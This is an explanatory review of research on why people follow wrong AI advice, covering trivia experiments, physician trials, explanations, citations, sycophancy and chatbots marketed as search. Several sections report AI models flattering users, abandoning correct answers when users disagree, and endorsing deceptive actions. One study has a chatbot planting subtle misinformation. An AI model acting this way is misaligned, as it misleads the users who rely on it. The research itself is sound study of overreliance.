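In the first experiment (Study 1a), people could send each question to the model. It failed to respond to about a tenth of the requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with recorded wrong answers (Study 1b) and used recordings from then on. The table shows what share of all six questions people declined to answer and what share they answered correctly. "Paid" means they earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

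| Study | Paid | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | no | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | no | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | no | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | no | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, advice shown unasked | no | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, advice shown unasked | yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

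With the AI available, people almost stopped declining to answer. They answered more questions but got fewer right, so the wrong advice must have replaced some answers that would have been correct. Some of those would probably have been lucky guesses, because the scoring was lenient. It accepted "a car" for Monica's vehicle, and green, brown or blue for the colour of a turtle in another film.

People in Study 2 also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Without payment, average confidence was 29.6 for people without the AI and 75.9 for people with it. Those with the AI answered about one question in ten correctly.

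Payment made people consult the AI somewhat less. In Study 3, they consulted it on an average of 4.53 of the six questions with payment, compared with 5.27 without. Payment also made people more accurate when advice was available, and in Studies 3 and 4 it made people with the AI slightly more likely to decline to answer. The researchers had predicted that payment would have a smaller effect on how often people declined when the AI was available than when it wasn't, but none of the three studies supported this.

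Even with payment, following the AI cost participants money. At the stated rates, paid participants in Study 3 who had the AI lost about 6 cents per question on average, while those without it lost about half a cent.

In Study 4, the advice appeared next to every question without people asking for it, much as an AI summary appears above search results. The results were close to those of Study 3. This is not very surprising, because people in Study 3 who weren't paid for accuracy had asked for advice on nearly every question. But it shows that the effect doesn't depend on people choosing to ask.

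Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers people's threshold for deciding they know enough to respond. Their figures also fit a simpler account, in which the threshold stays the same and people just believe the advice. The payment rule makes answering worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above one half. Paid participants with the AI in Study 2 had an average confidence of 73.5, so answering was usually worthwhile by their own estimate, but that estimate was too high. The researchers list trust in the AI among the explanations that future experiments should separate.

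They also argue that the participants can't have been delegating sensibly, because the advice was nearly always wrong. But the participants didn't know this, and had little chance to find out from six questions without feedback. Someone who had often asked chatbots about films would have had some reason to expect a right answer, as the results from the other three models indicate. Guo and colleagues raised this problem of hindsight about measures of overreliance in general. The experiments show that people rarely notice when a question falls outside a model's knowledge, but not that trusting the model would have been unreasonable given what they knew at the time.

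### Physicians with AI training

Both sets of experiments used puzzles or trivia, so participants had no professional knowledge to fall back on. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o alongside conventional references. Half of them could see sound recommendations on all six cases, while for the other half the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations on three of the cases. Three physicians graded both the diagnoses and the reasoning without knowing which group each participant was in.

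Physicians with the sound recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those with the flawed ones 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points (plausible range 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians in the first group ranked the correct diagnosis as most likely in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% in the second. Consulting GPT-4o was optional, and about 70% of each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

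The 14-point gap in the physician trial isn't comparable to the 14-point fall in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, which compared people who had wrong advice with people who had none. The physician trial had no group working without AI, so we can't tell from it whether physicians do worse with a partly wrong chatbot than with no chatbot. Its gap, like those in the mammogram study, combines the harm from wrong advice with the help from correct advice. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, the gap between results with correct advice (71.0%) and with wrong advice (31.5%) was almost 40 points, of which only 14 were harm.

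However, averaging over all six cases dilutes the effect of the errors, because only three cases contained them. If the two groups did equally well on the three sound cases, the gap on the flawed ones was about 28 points. All the physicians had received 20 hours of training, which did not make them immune to the errors. The effect might have been larger without the training, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

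A trial with real patients found less cause for concern. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested PreA, a chatbot that assisted with patients' visits to specialists. The researchers looked for signs that doctors had copied its assessments into their notes. A computer classifier did barely better than chance at telling the notes of doctors who had PreA's help from those of doctors who didn't. The researchers also found no significant differences in diagnoses, test orders or treatment plans.

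The researchers call this compelling evidence that the doctors did not directly adopt the chatbot's content. That is reassuring about wholesale copying, but a doctor who accepts a correct assessment may write much the same note as one who reaches it independently. The analysis gives little indication of what the doctors would have done if PreA had been wrong.

### Is deference to generative AI stronger?

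Students in the 1999 flight simulator followed 65% of the aid's wrong instructions. They would hardly have made those errors without the aid, so it caused nearly all of them. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people followed the chatbot's wrong answers 79.8% of the time, but the share attributable to the chatbot is closer to the 27 points estimated above. By this measure the cockpit aid had the larger effect, although the raw percentages suggest the opposite. Neither comparison is good evidence of which is more persuasive, because the simulator kept people's hands and eyes busy while they watched gauges, whereas the chatbot experiment gave them arithmetic puzzles that many couldn't solve.

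Comparisons with human advice have a similar problem. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that people usually give other people's advice too little weight, moving only about a third of the way from their own view towards the adviser's. Their participants seemed to give the AI's advice too much weight. But the one-third figure applies only when people start with a view of their own, and few people have one about Monica's car. A fair comparison would need a friend or a film critic to give the same wrong answers to the same questions.

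A fair test has to keep the advice the same, with the same errors on the same questions, and change only its apparent source or its form. Labelling the advice as coming from a chatbot, an older program or a human expert would show the effect of people's beliefs about AI. Replacing a bare recommendation with a chatbot's paragraph of explanation, for example, would show the effect of how the chatbot writes. The test should also include people who receive no advice, and record what participants do as well as what they think of the advice.

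The cooperation game mentioned earlier, in which people relied more on advice labelled as coming from an AI, meets several of these conditions. *Overtrust in Algorithms* (2023) describes the plan for the experiment. One player starts with some money and either keeps it or hands all of it to a partner. If the player hands it over, the money triples, and the partner then keeps everything or gives half back. A player who hands over $10 ends up with $15 or nothing, so handing it over makes money on average only if the chance of getting half back is above two in three. Players change partners every round and can see each new partner's past decisions. In one round they also receive advice, labelled as coming from either an expert or a generative AI model. A control group without advice shows what people would conclude from the past decisions alone.

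Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024) report in *Trust and reliance on AI* that people followed the AI's advice even against their own assessment, and that this often hurt third parties as well as themselves. They call this overreliance, which here means following advice that conflicts with the evidence. Such advice may still turn out to be right, because no one can know in advance what a partner will do. The experiment dates from about 2023, when chatbots were new to most people, and beliefs about them may have changed since.

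Other experiments have not found a general preference for AI advice. In the X-ray study by Gaube and colleagues, doctors tended to follow wrong advice whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human. *Do humans trust advice more if it comes from AI?* (Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and Gerstenberg, 2022) found that people's trust in AI advice depended partly on how well they believed AI performs, but once they had accepted the advice, they treated it much like advice from other people.

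People's opinions of AI advice can also differ from its effect on them. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people decided on a donation after discussing it with a chatbot, after discussing it with another person, or without advice. They rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but also as more sycophantic (more inclined to flatter or agree with them). The chatbot had shared more facts and stated its opinion more often. Yet donations did not differ between the three groups, so the experiment can't show which adviser people would defer to more.

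Experiments on financial advice come closest to separating the effect of the advice's source from that of its style. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) describes one in which 285 US adults judged advice on eight decisions. The researchers kept the underlying recommendation the same but independently varied its style (that of an AI, an expert or an online community) and the label naming its source. Style affected people's judgments of the message and its safety more than the label did, and people liked the expert style best even without labels. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) reports that people rated the overall quality of the same AI-style advice nearly half a standard deviation higher with an "expert" label than with no label. If people generally assumed that machines know best, the expert label should not have helped so much. But these works also report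 opinions rather than behaviour, so neither shows whether people would have followed the advice with their own money.

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) reports that people considered AI-generated medical answers as valid as doctors' answers, even though the AI's answers had low accuracy. This is evidence of misplaced trust, but equal ratings don't suggest that people defer to AI more than to doctors.

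The few experiments that hold the advice constant have mixed results on whether an AI label increases deference, and none of those described here compares how people respond to the same wrong advice from a chatbot and from an older kind of aid. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes the same gap in medicine. It says that fluent, assured language could plausibly make automation bias more likely, but reports finding no studies that had tested this directly. The evidence so far supports the claim that people often follow generative AI when it is wrong, but not that they follow it more than they would follow a person or an older machine.

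### What planted errors and small rewards allow one to conclude

The chatbot in Shaw and Nave's experiments was wrong on half of the questions, and the advice in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments was almost always wrong. Researchers plant so many errors because they would otherwise need enormous samples to observe enough of them. The overall results are therefore weak evidence of whether using a chatbot is a good idea. Shaw and Nave's participants still did slightly better with the chatbot than without it. Right advice raised accuracy by 25 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by 14, so at those rates the chatbot would have lowered accuracy overall only if it had been wrong on more than about 64% of questions. If it had been wrong on 5%, accuracy would have been about 69%, compared with 46% for people working alone.

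Studies with planted errors can show how people respond to an error once it occurs, but that response may depend on how often the system is wrong, because people watch a reliable system less closely. In the mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, the first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system before 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The high error rate may have mattered less in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, since participants got no feedback and seem not to have noticed it. They may have treated the chatbot much as they would treat one that was usually right. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether the drop in people declining to answer is as large when the advice is usually correct. The size of the effect could well be different, though it would be odd if reliable advice made people more willing to say that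 they didn't know.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which pathologists worked with an AI system (not a chatbot) that suggested diagnoses. The system had a realistic error rate and was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, or 2.3%. By the trial's strict definition, adopting its errors caused harm in 12 observations, which is 0.2% of the total but 10% of those in which the system was wrong. The 0.2% is relevant to a hospital deciding whether to buy the system, but the 10% is the figure to compare with experiments that plant errors. It is lower than most of the figures above, perhaps because the pathologists were doing a job they knew well.

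Most participants in these experiments lost little or nothing by being wrong, and the physicians' patients were fictitious. People follow wrong advice less when they are paid for accuracy, so the rates from unpaid conditions probably overstate how often the same people would follow wrong advice about their savings or a medicine. Many questions people ask chatbots have low stakes, however, and for those the unpaid conditions may be fairly realistic.

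The paid conditions aren't a complete guide to serious decisions either. Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use outside help, so they could check an answer only by working it out themselves, while a person with a question about a medicine can ask a pharmacist. But the participants who followed wrong advice least often were told within seconds whether each answer was right, and someone who takes a chatbot's advice about a pension may not find out for twenty years.

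## What makes AI answers so easy to believe?

In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people felt about as confident after wrong advice as after right advice. The chatbot presented both as an answer with a short explanation, so participants had little way to tell them apart unless they could solve the problem themselves. Wrong answers might be convincing because of features of the text, such as its length or confident wording, or because of the chatbot's manner, such as its readiness to agree. Researchers have varied many of these features separately, but they have often measured only how much people say they trust an answer.

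### Right and wrong answers look alike

When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it computes a probability for each option, and the probability of the option it picks tends to be higher when that option is correct. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, treated this probability as the model's confidence. For short trivia answers, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". Chatbot users normally see only the text, so the researchers compared the model's confidence with how confident people were in its answers after reading the text.

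In the first of two experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, 122 people each read 40 questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o, all now old models. They estimated the probability that each answer was right. To measure how well these estimates separated right answers from wrong ones, the researchers calculated the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgment 1. The people scored about 0.59 or 0.60, while the models' own confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78.

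People also overestimated the models on the multiple-choice questions. With GPT-3.5, their estimates were off by about 29 percentage points on average. Part of this gap probably arose because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the model was unsure. As a result, GPT-3.5 got only 55% right, and anyone who expected its usual performance would have guessed too high. The choice of questions can't explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, because someone who overrates every answer can still rank the right ones above the wrong ones.

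Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were not clearly better at this. Few of them had specialist knowledge, though, and following the model was not a bad policy for them. When they gave their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose differently, they were right in 33% of cases and the model in 39%.

Fluent writing plausibly adds to the problem, since people who write clearly about a subject often know something about it. But the evidence for fluency as a separate cause is weak. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), evaluators judged answers from several models over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and accepted well-written wrong answers as credible. But the study did not test the same errors in clumsy prose, so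 the difficulty of the tasks could explain the pattern just as well. That comparison would be easy to make, since a language model can rewrite the answers to be less fluent.

Small errors in a conversation may be especially hard to notice. *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which a chatbot slipped slightly false details into conversations with users. Those users formed more false memories and remembered less of the correct information.

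### Confident wording and length

In their second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues instructed the models to write that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure of an answer. They also varied the length of the explanations. Long ones were typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. A third version gave only the answer and the statement of confidence. None of the 179 participants saw the same question twice.

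The wording had a strong effect with all three models. People gave the highest estimates to answers that began with "I am sure" and the lowest to those that began with "I am not sure". They were also more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident in answers with no explanation. But the extra text did not help them judge the answers. On the measure described above, they scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

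Both habits make sense with human speakers. People who say "I am not sure" usually have a reason, and people who can talk for a minute about why an answer is right have usually at least thought about it. A language model can produce a hundred words in support of almost any answer. Its ordinary wording also reveals little about its internal confidence, and Steyvers and colleagues found that people were better at judging the answers when the wording matched that confidence.

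The published comparison of wordings and lengths found an effect on people's estimates of how likely an answer is to be correct. It does not show that people who find a wrong answer more probable also adopt it more often.

### Explanations and citations

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured whether people adopted wrong answers. They began by watching 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions while thinking aloud. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and in 9 of these the person ended up agreeing with it. Participants said that explanations, any contradictions they noticed, and links to sources affected how much they relied on an answer.

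The researchers then tested these features on 308 people. Each participant answered eight questions that each had two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. An imaginary AI system called Theta supplied an answer to every question. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, half came with a paragraph of explanation and half came with three clickable links, in every combination. ChatGPT wrote the explanations for the wrong answers when the researchers asked it why those answers were correct.

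The last column below is the average accuracy for each version, calculated from the other two.

| Theta's response | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

People accepted bare wrong answers more often than bare right ones because Kim and colleagues had picked questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study, so the wrong answers seemed more plausible to begin with. The high acceptance rates are therefore weak evidence of Theta's influence, as with the tempting answers in Shaw and Nave's experiments. The differences between the rows are more informative, because each participant saw a randomly chosen version of an answer.

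Adding an explanation to a bare answer raised acceptance by 11 points when the answer was right and by about 5 when it was wrong. When the answer already had sources, adding an explanation raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 9 points. Explanations also made people less interested in asking more. After a bare wrong answer, 65.3% of participants wrote down a follow-up question, compared with 27.6% after a wrong answer with an explanation. Still, explanations improved accuracy slightly more than they harmed it here, even though Theta was wrong half the time, and they would presumably help more with a more accurate system.

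Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted the answers they were supposed to support. For example, Theta's wrong answer about Brazil was yes, but its explanation gave Brazil's population as around 213 million and South America's as around 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. These contradictions are the experiment's closest equivalent to the highlighted route that ran through a wall in the maze study, because they let people find the error without knowing the subject. People still accepted 69.7% of these answers, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. The comparison involves only three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways.

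Sources had the opposite effect from explanations, reducing acceptance of Theta's wrong answers by 10 points when there was no explanation and by 6 when there was one. The links led to real pages, most of them accurate, so people who followed them had a good chance of finding the right answer. But 189 of the 308 participants never clicked one. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked still got only 37.0% of the questions right, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but ignored them. Those who clicked may have been more careful anyway.

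Less reliable citations could do harm. According to *Just Checking* (2025), an experiment by Li and Aral found that people trust AI-generated text more when it has citations and links, even if these are incorrect or made up. *HalluHard* found that chatbots with web search often cite a real source that does not support the claim. Kim and colleagues' links were more reliable, so their finding is probably close to the best that citations can do for readers who rarely open them.

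A smaller experiment tested explanations on problems that participants were unlikely to solve. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave 125 people with a high school education eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Participants judged whether an AI's answers were correct and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. Half the answers were wrong. One group of 25 saw only the answers. The others also saw either an argument for the answer, arguments for and against it, the model's reasoning trace (the intermediate text it produced before answering) or a summary of that trace.

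| What participants saw | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations make people more likely to accept answers, whether or not the answers are correct. Their figures support this for right answers but barely for wrong ones. Reasoning traces made no difference to how often people accepted wrong answers, and one-sided explanations raised acceptance by about 4 percentage points. Each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so a difference of 7 points in either direction could easily be due to chance. The same caution applies to the apparent benefit of two-sided explanations. The 4-point rise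 is similar to what Kim and colleagues found with many more people, but it adds little to their evidence.

When participants found a reasoning trace helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer, they judged the answer correct 86.7% of the time. Of the answers they accepted in those cases, 43.9% were wrong.

### Uneven ability

A convincing answer may also affect what people expect from the next one. If a colleague can solve differential equations, people can safely assume that the colleague can add. Researchers say AI has a "jagged frontier" because it can do some things that people find very hard but fail at something easy. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) mentions systems that could summarise vast amounts of text and speak dozens of languages but miscounted the letters in common words. A user who has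 watched a chatbot pass a hard test may see no point in checking its answer to an easy question.

If people reason like this, an error on an easy task should surprise them more than an error on a hard one. Anthis and colleagues cite earlier studies that support this, in which people thought a system was less accurate after it failed at something easy. Their own experiment tested whether such failures also make people less willing to use the system.

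In one experiment, 577 US adults saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written instructions. The tool failed once, three times or five times. Some participants saw it fail on the simplest diagrams, and others on the most complex. Participants then had eight diagrams to produce, each worth 50 cents if successful, and could bid for the chance to use the tool on each one. The computer drew a random price, and participants who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, it makes sense to bid exactly what one expects to win.

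People bid less after more errors, averaging 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Where the errors were hardly mattered. Bids averaged 23 cents after easy errors and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers had predicted a clear gap that would widen with the number of errors, but they found neither.

The bids also responded little to the tool's record. If participants had expected it to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration, they should have bid about 45, 35 and 25 cents. Their bids may have differed from these amounts because they allowed for their own mistakes in writing the instructions, or because they disliked gambling. Even so, raising the error rate from 10% to 50% reduced their bids by only about a fifth.

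The study found some signs of the predicted effect. People lowered their ratings of how useful AI would be slightly more after easy errors than after hard ones. Among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, those who had seen five easy errors bid less than those who had seen five hard ones. The researchers had not predicted this second pattern and found it while exploring the data. Perhaps people who follow the subject have already heard that AI fails at unexpected tasks.

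This result counts against the idea that people judge AI by human standards of difficulty, but it doesn't show that uneven ability is harmless. The errors were grouped at one end of the scale, so participants could learn the pattern. Someone who had learned that the tool failed on simple diagrams could bid low on those and high on complex ones, and average about the same bid as someone who had learned the opposite. Chatbot users seldom see errors grouped so clearly. They may see several impressive answers and notice no errors on easy questions, because they didn't check those answers.

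### A conversational manner

In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that could imitate a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. ELIZA had no knowledge to offer, but some people confided in it, and Weizenbaum was troubled that they credited it with understanding. Modern chatbots can converse much better, and they also make factual claims.

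In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested whether a conversational style makes false claims more credible. They told 477 people they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant picked a question from a prepared list, received a false answer and rated its credibility (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). Some of the answers were absurd, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. The assistant was highly conversational with some participants and less so with others.

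People trusted the highly conversational version more, even when its information was blatantly wrong. Liao and Sundar explain this using the negative machine heuristic, the belief that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgments or detect emotions. The machine heuristic described earlier is a more favorable view of machines. A chatty assistant seems less mechanical, so the negative belief is less likely to come to mind. Sundar also points out that the replies fit the user's question so closely that they feel tailored.

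The evidence for the effect of style is stronger than the evidence for the explanation, because the experimenters controlled the style but not what people believed about machines. Because the experiment included only false answers, it can't show whether a conversational manner makes people worse at telling true claims from false ones or makes everything sound more credible. A higher credibility rating for the claim about ginger also does not mean that anyone would refuse chemotherapy. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) provides more direct evidence of overreliance. It found that a warm manner increased agreement with a chatbot's incorrect answers.

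### Agreement and flattery

Chatbots also tend to agree with their users. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a test on medical and mathematical questions in which models gave sycophantic responses in 58.2% of cases. In 14.7% of cases, a model abandoned a correct answer for an incorrect one after the user disagreed.

Several experiments have tested how this affects users in personal conflicts. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 leading models with human advisers. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when those actions involved deception or something illegal. The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. According to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, some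 participants imagined themselves in a written story about a conflict and read an AI's response to it, while others discussed a question from their own lives with a chatbot.

A single exchange with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. Yet in the study's 2025 preprint, they rated its responses 9% higher in quality than those of a non-sycophantic version, and trusted its competence and integrity more. According to PsyPost, people often described the flattering chatbots as fair and honest.

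In the experiments with written stories, the comparison AI was instructed to be critical but polite. Its criticism may explain some of the difference, since it could have made people more willing to apologise than they would have been without any advice. Personal conflicts also have no agreed correct answer, so these experiments can't measure how many wrong answers people accepted.

*Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) reports an experiment in which novices worked on a problem-solving task with two chatbots, one highly sycophantic and one less so. They relied too much on the more sycophantic chatbot's answers and did worse at the task when using it, and most of them did not notice the difference between the two. This is better evidence about overreliance than the experiments on personal conflicts, although the participants were beginners who probably had many misconceptions for the chatbot to agree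 with.

Measures that count only the right answers that users change to wrong ones after bad advice are poorly suited to studying sycophancy, because a sycophantic chatbot does most of its harm when the user is already wrong. In the invented example at the start, wrong advice that matched a wrong first answer had no visible effect. The harm in such cases is that the user misses a correction that a better adviser would have offered. To detect it, a researcher has to compare the sycophantic chatbot with one that disagrees when it should.

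In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had participants discuss contested policy topics or write emails with one of four chatbots, which ranged from strongly sycophantic to one instructed to put accuracy before agreement. The type of chatbot did not significantly affect how often people changed their opinions. However, people who talked to the accuracy-first chatbot were more likely to lose some confidence in their view than those who talked to an ordinary one. These results fit the idea that agreement mostly leaves people's views unchanged. They also suggest that one conversation seldom changes political opinions, whatever the chatbot's manner.

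### Stated trust and actual acceptance

The evidence for these features is uneven. The table separates effects on whether people adopt wrong answers from effects on what they say about an answer or its source. A dash means none of the experiments described above reported the comparison.

| Feature | Acceptance of wrong answers | Stated trust, confidence or credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | – | – |
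| Confident wording | – | higher |
| Greater length | – | higher |
| Attached explanation | 5 to 9 points higher (Kim and colleagues) | higher |
| Links to accurate sources | 6 to 10 points lower | higher |
| False or invented citations | – | higher |
| Conversational style | – | higher |
| Warmth | higher (Yazan and colleagues) | higher |
| Sycophancy | higher among novices | higher |

Almost every feature tested raises people's stated trust, but far fewer have been shown to make people adopt wrong answers, and the two effects don't always go together. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding sources to a bare wrong answer raised people's average confidence in their final answers from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale, but people accepted the wrong answer less often. Many of them may have been confident because they had just read a source that contradicted the AI's answer. Cheng and colleagues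 compared a warm style with a neutral one, and The Decoder reports that the warm style moderately affected people's trust in the AI's integrity but had no significant effect on how they judged their own fault.

Trust ratings still matter for later behavior. Someone who trusts a chatbot more after a pleasant conversation may consult it more often and check its answers less, but an experiment that ends after one answer would not measure either change.

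### What user ratings reward

Post-training partly rewards answers that people prefer. Developers usually identify these by asking people to choose between two or more answers. If people like a feature of an answer for reasons unrelated to accuracy, the model will tend to acquire it.

Participants in a study by Kim and colleagues rated how well each response justified its answer, from 1 to 7. Answers without an explanation averaged 2.58 when they were right and 2.81 when they were wrong. Answers with an explanation averaged 5.52 and 5.51, respectively. A model rewarded with these scores would learn to add explanations, but not which answers were correct. Kim and colleagues note that people generally prefer longer and more detailed explanations, which may be why chatbots rarely give an answer on its own.

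Agreement can win in the same way, even when some raters know better. Suppose that raters choose between a correct answer that contradicts the user and a wrong one that agrees. A share $k$ of the raters know the subject and choose the correct answer. Among the rest, a share $q$ prefer the agreeable one. The wrong answer wins most comparisons when

$$(1-k)\,q > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

If one rater in five knows the subject and picks the correct answer, the wrong answer still wins when more than 62.5% of the others prefer it. This can happen even if nobody wants a flattering chatbot and most raters sincerely believe they are choosing the better answer.

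In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), most participants who could choose between response styles chose the sycophantic one because it made them feel most understood, not because they thought its advice was better. Asking which response they liked would have favoured sycophancy, but asking about the quality of the advice might not have.

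It is unclear how much of the confidence in chatbots' answers comes from such ratings. Steyvers and colleagues only hypothesize that ratings contribute, and they offer a second hypothesis that doesn't involve them. A model produces its text in order, and once it has stated an answer, the words most likely to follow are ones that support it. The explanation therefore sounds assertive even if the model's internal confidence in the answer was low. Newer models that work through a problem before answering may be less prone to this, but they have still usually reached an answer before they write the explanation a user reads.

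Developers can also steer models away from agreement without changing the ratings. Naveed and Fain tested versions of their chatbot on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, while pressuring them in conversation. The ordinary version answered 59.6% of the questions correctly, and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%. A version instructed to put accuracy first and judge claims on their merits answered 81.9% correctly.

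## How did chatbots come to be seen as a substitute for search?

People's expectations of an answer depend partly on what they think the product is. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a better search engine, rather than a toy, may ask it whether two medicines are safe together and expect the reliability they are used to from search. Companies have encouraged the comparison with search through their claims about their products and through designs that resemble a search engine. Google and Microsoft have also put generated answers on the search page itself, where people see them without asking for them. These influences usually occur together, so it is difficult to tell how much each contributes.

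### What the companies claimed

The idea of replacing search results with an answer is older than ChatGPT. In 2021, the Google paper *Rethinking Search* proposed systems that would answer questions as an expert would, instead of finding documents that might contain the answer. *Situating Search* (Shah and Bender, 2022) describes two other Google projects from 2021 with similar aims. LaMDA was a language model built for conversation, and MUM was meant to spare people several searches for one task. Google's example was a hiker who had climbed Mount Adams and wanted to know how to prepare differently for Mount Fuji.

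OpenAI released ChatGPT as a "research preview" in November 2022. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and academic economists, reports that it had more than a million registered users within five days. Google and Microsoft announced their own chatbots one day apart in February 2023.

Google was ambivalent about whether its chatbot, Bard, was a search product. Pichai (2023), in *An important next step on our AI journey*, introduced it as an "experimental conversational AI service" and promised separate features for Google Search that would "distill complex information and multiple perspectives into easy-to-digest formats", as The Decoder reported. Some of the comparison with search came from the press. SiliconANGLE's *Google debuts AI-powered Bard chatbot for conversational search* (2023) called Bard "an artificial intelligence search tool"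 that would return a detailed answer instead of a list of links. Within a month, the head of Bard told Google's employees that it was "a collaborative A.I. service" and "not search", according to Mollman (2023), in *Google's head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees*.

Microsoft had no such hesitation about its new version of Bing, which ran on an OpenAI model. Microsoft (2023) announced that it was "reinventing search". It estimated that half of the world's 10 billion daily searches "go unanswered", but didn't explain how it got the figure. It said Bing would now give "complete answers", so that someone baking a cake, for example, could find a substitute for eggs "without scrolling through multiple results". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that the "race starts today" in search, and the product carried advertisements from the start (Goldman, 2023, *The ‘Race Starts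 Today’ in Search as Microsoft Reveals New OpenAI-Powered Bing*). Three months later Microsoft described Bing's results as "current, cited and conversational".

Google soon moved in the same direction. In May 2023 it began putting generative AI into its main search engine (Liedtke, 2023, *Google is putting A.I. into its dominant search engine*). A year later, 14 months after the head of Bard told employees that Bard was not search, Google released AI Overviews to everyone in the United States. Reid (2024) announced the release in *Generative AI in Search*, subtitled "Let Google do the searching for you", and promised to "take the legwork out of searching".

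Reid, who ran Google Search, also drew on the search engine's reputation. She wrote that Google had spent 25 years building up billions of facts so that people could get "information you can trust in the blink of an eye". The phrase describes the existing search engine, but the next sentence introduces generative AI. A reader could easily mistakenly conclude that the new summaries were just a quicker way to get the same facts.

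Other companies also made the comparison with search. OpenAI gave ChatGPT a web search function in 2024, and the start-up Perplexity calls its product an "answer engine". In 2025 Google added AI Mode, which Pew Research Center's *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* describes as an experimental search mode that generates interactive results.

### Design and default placement

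A chatbot looks much like a search engine. The user types a question into a box and gets an answer, often with links. But a search engine mostly shows extracts from pages that somebody wrote, with the name of each site beside them, whereas a chatbot composes its own text. Microsoft made this difference harder to see in 2023 by combining "search, browsing and chat into one unified experience". The effect of the resemblance alone is hard to judge, because products that look like search are usually also advertised as search.

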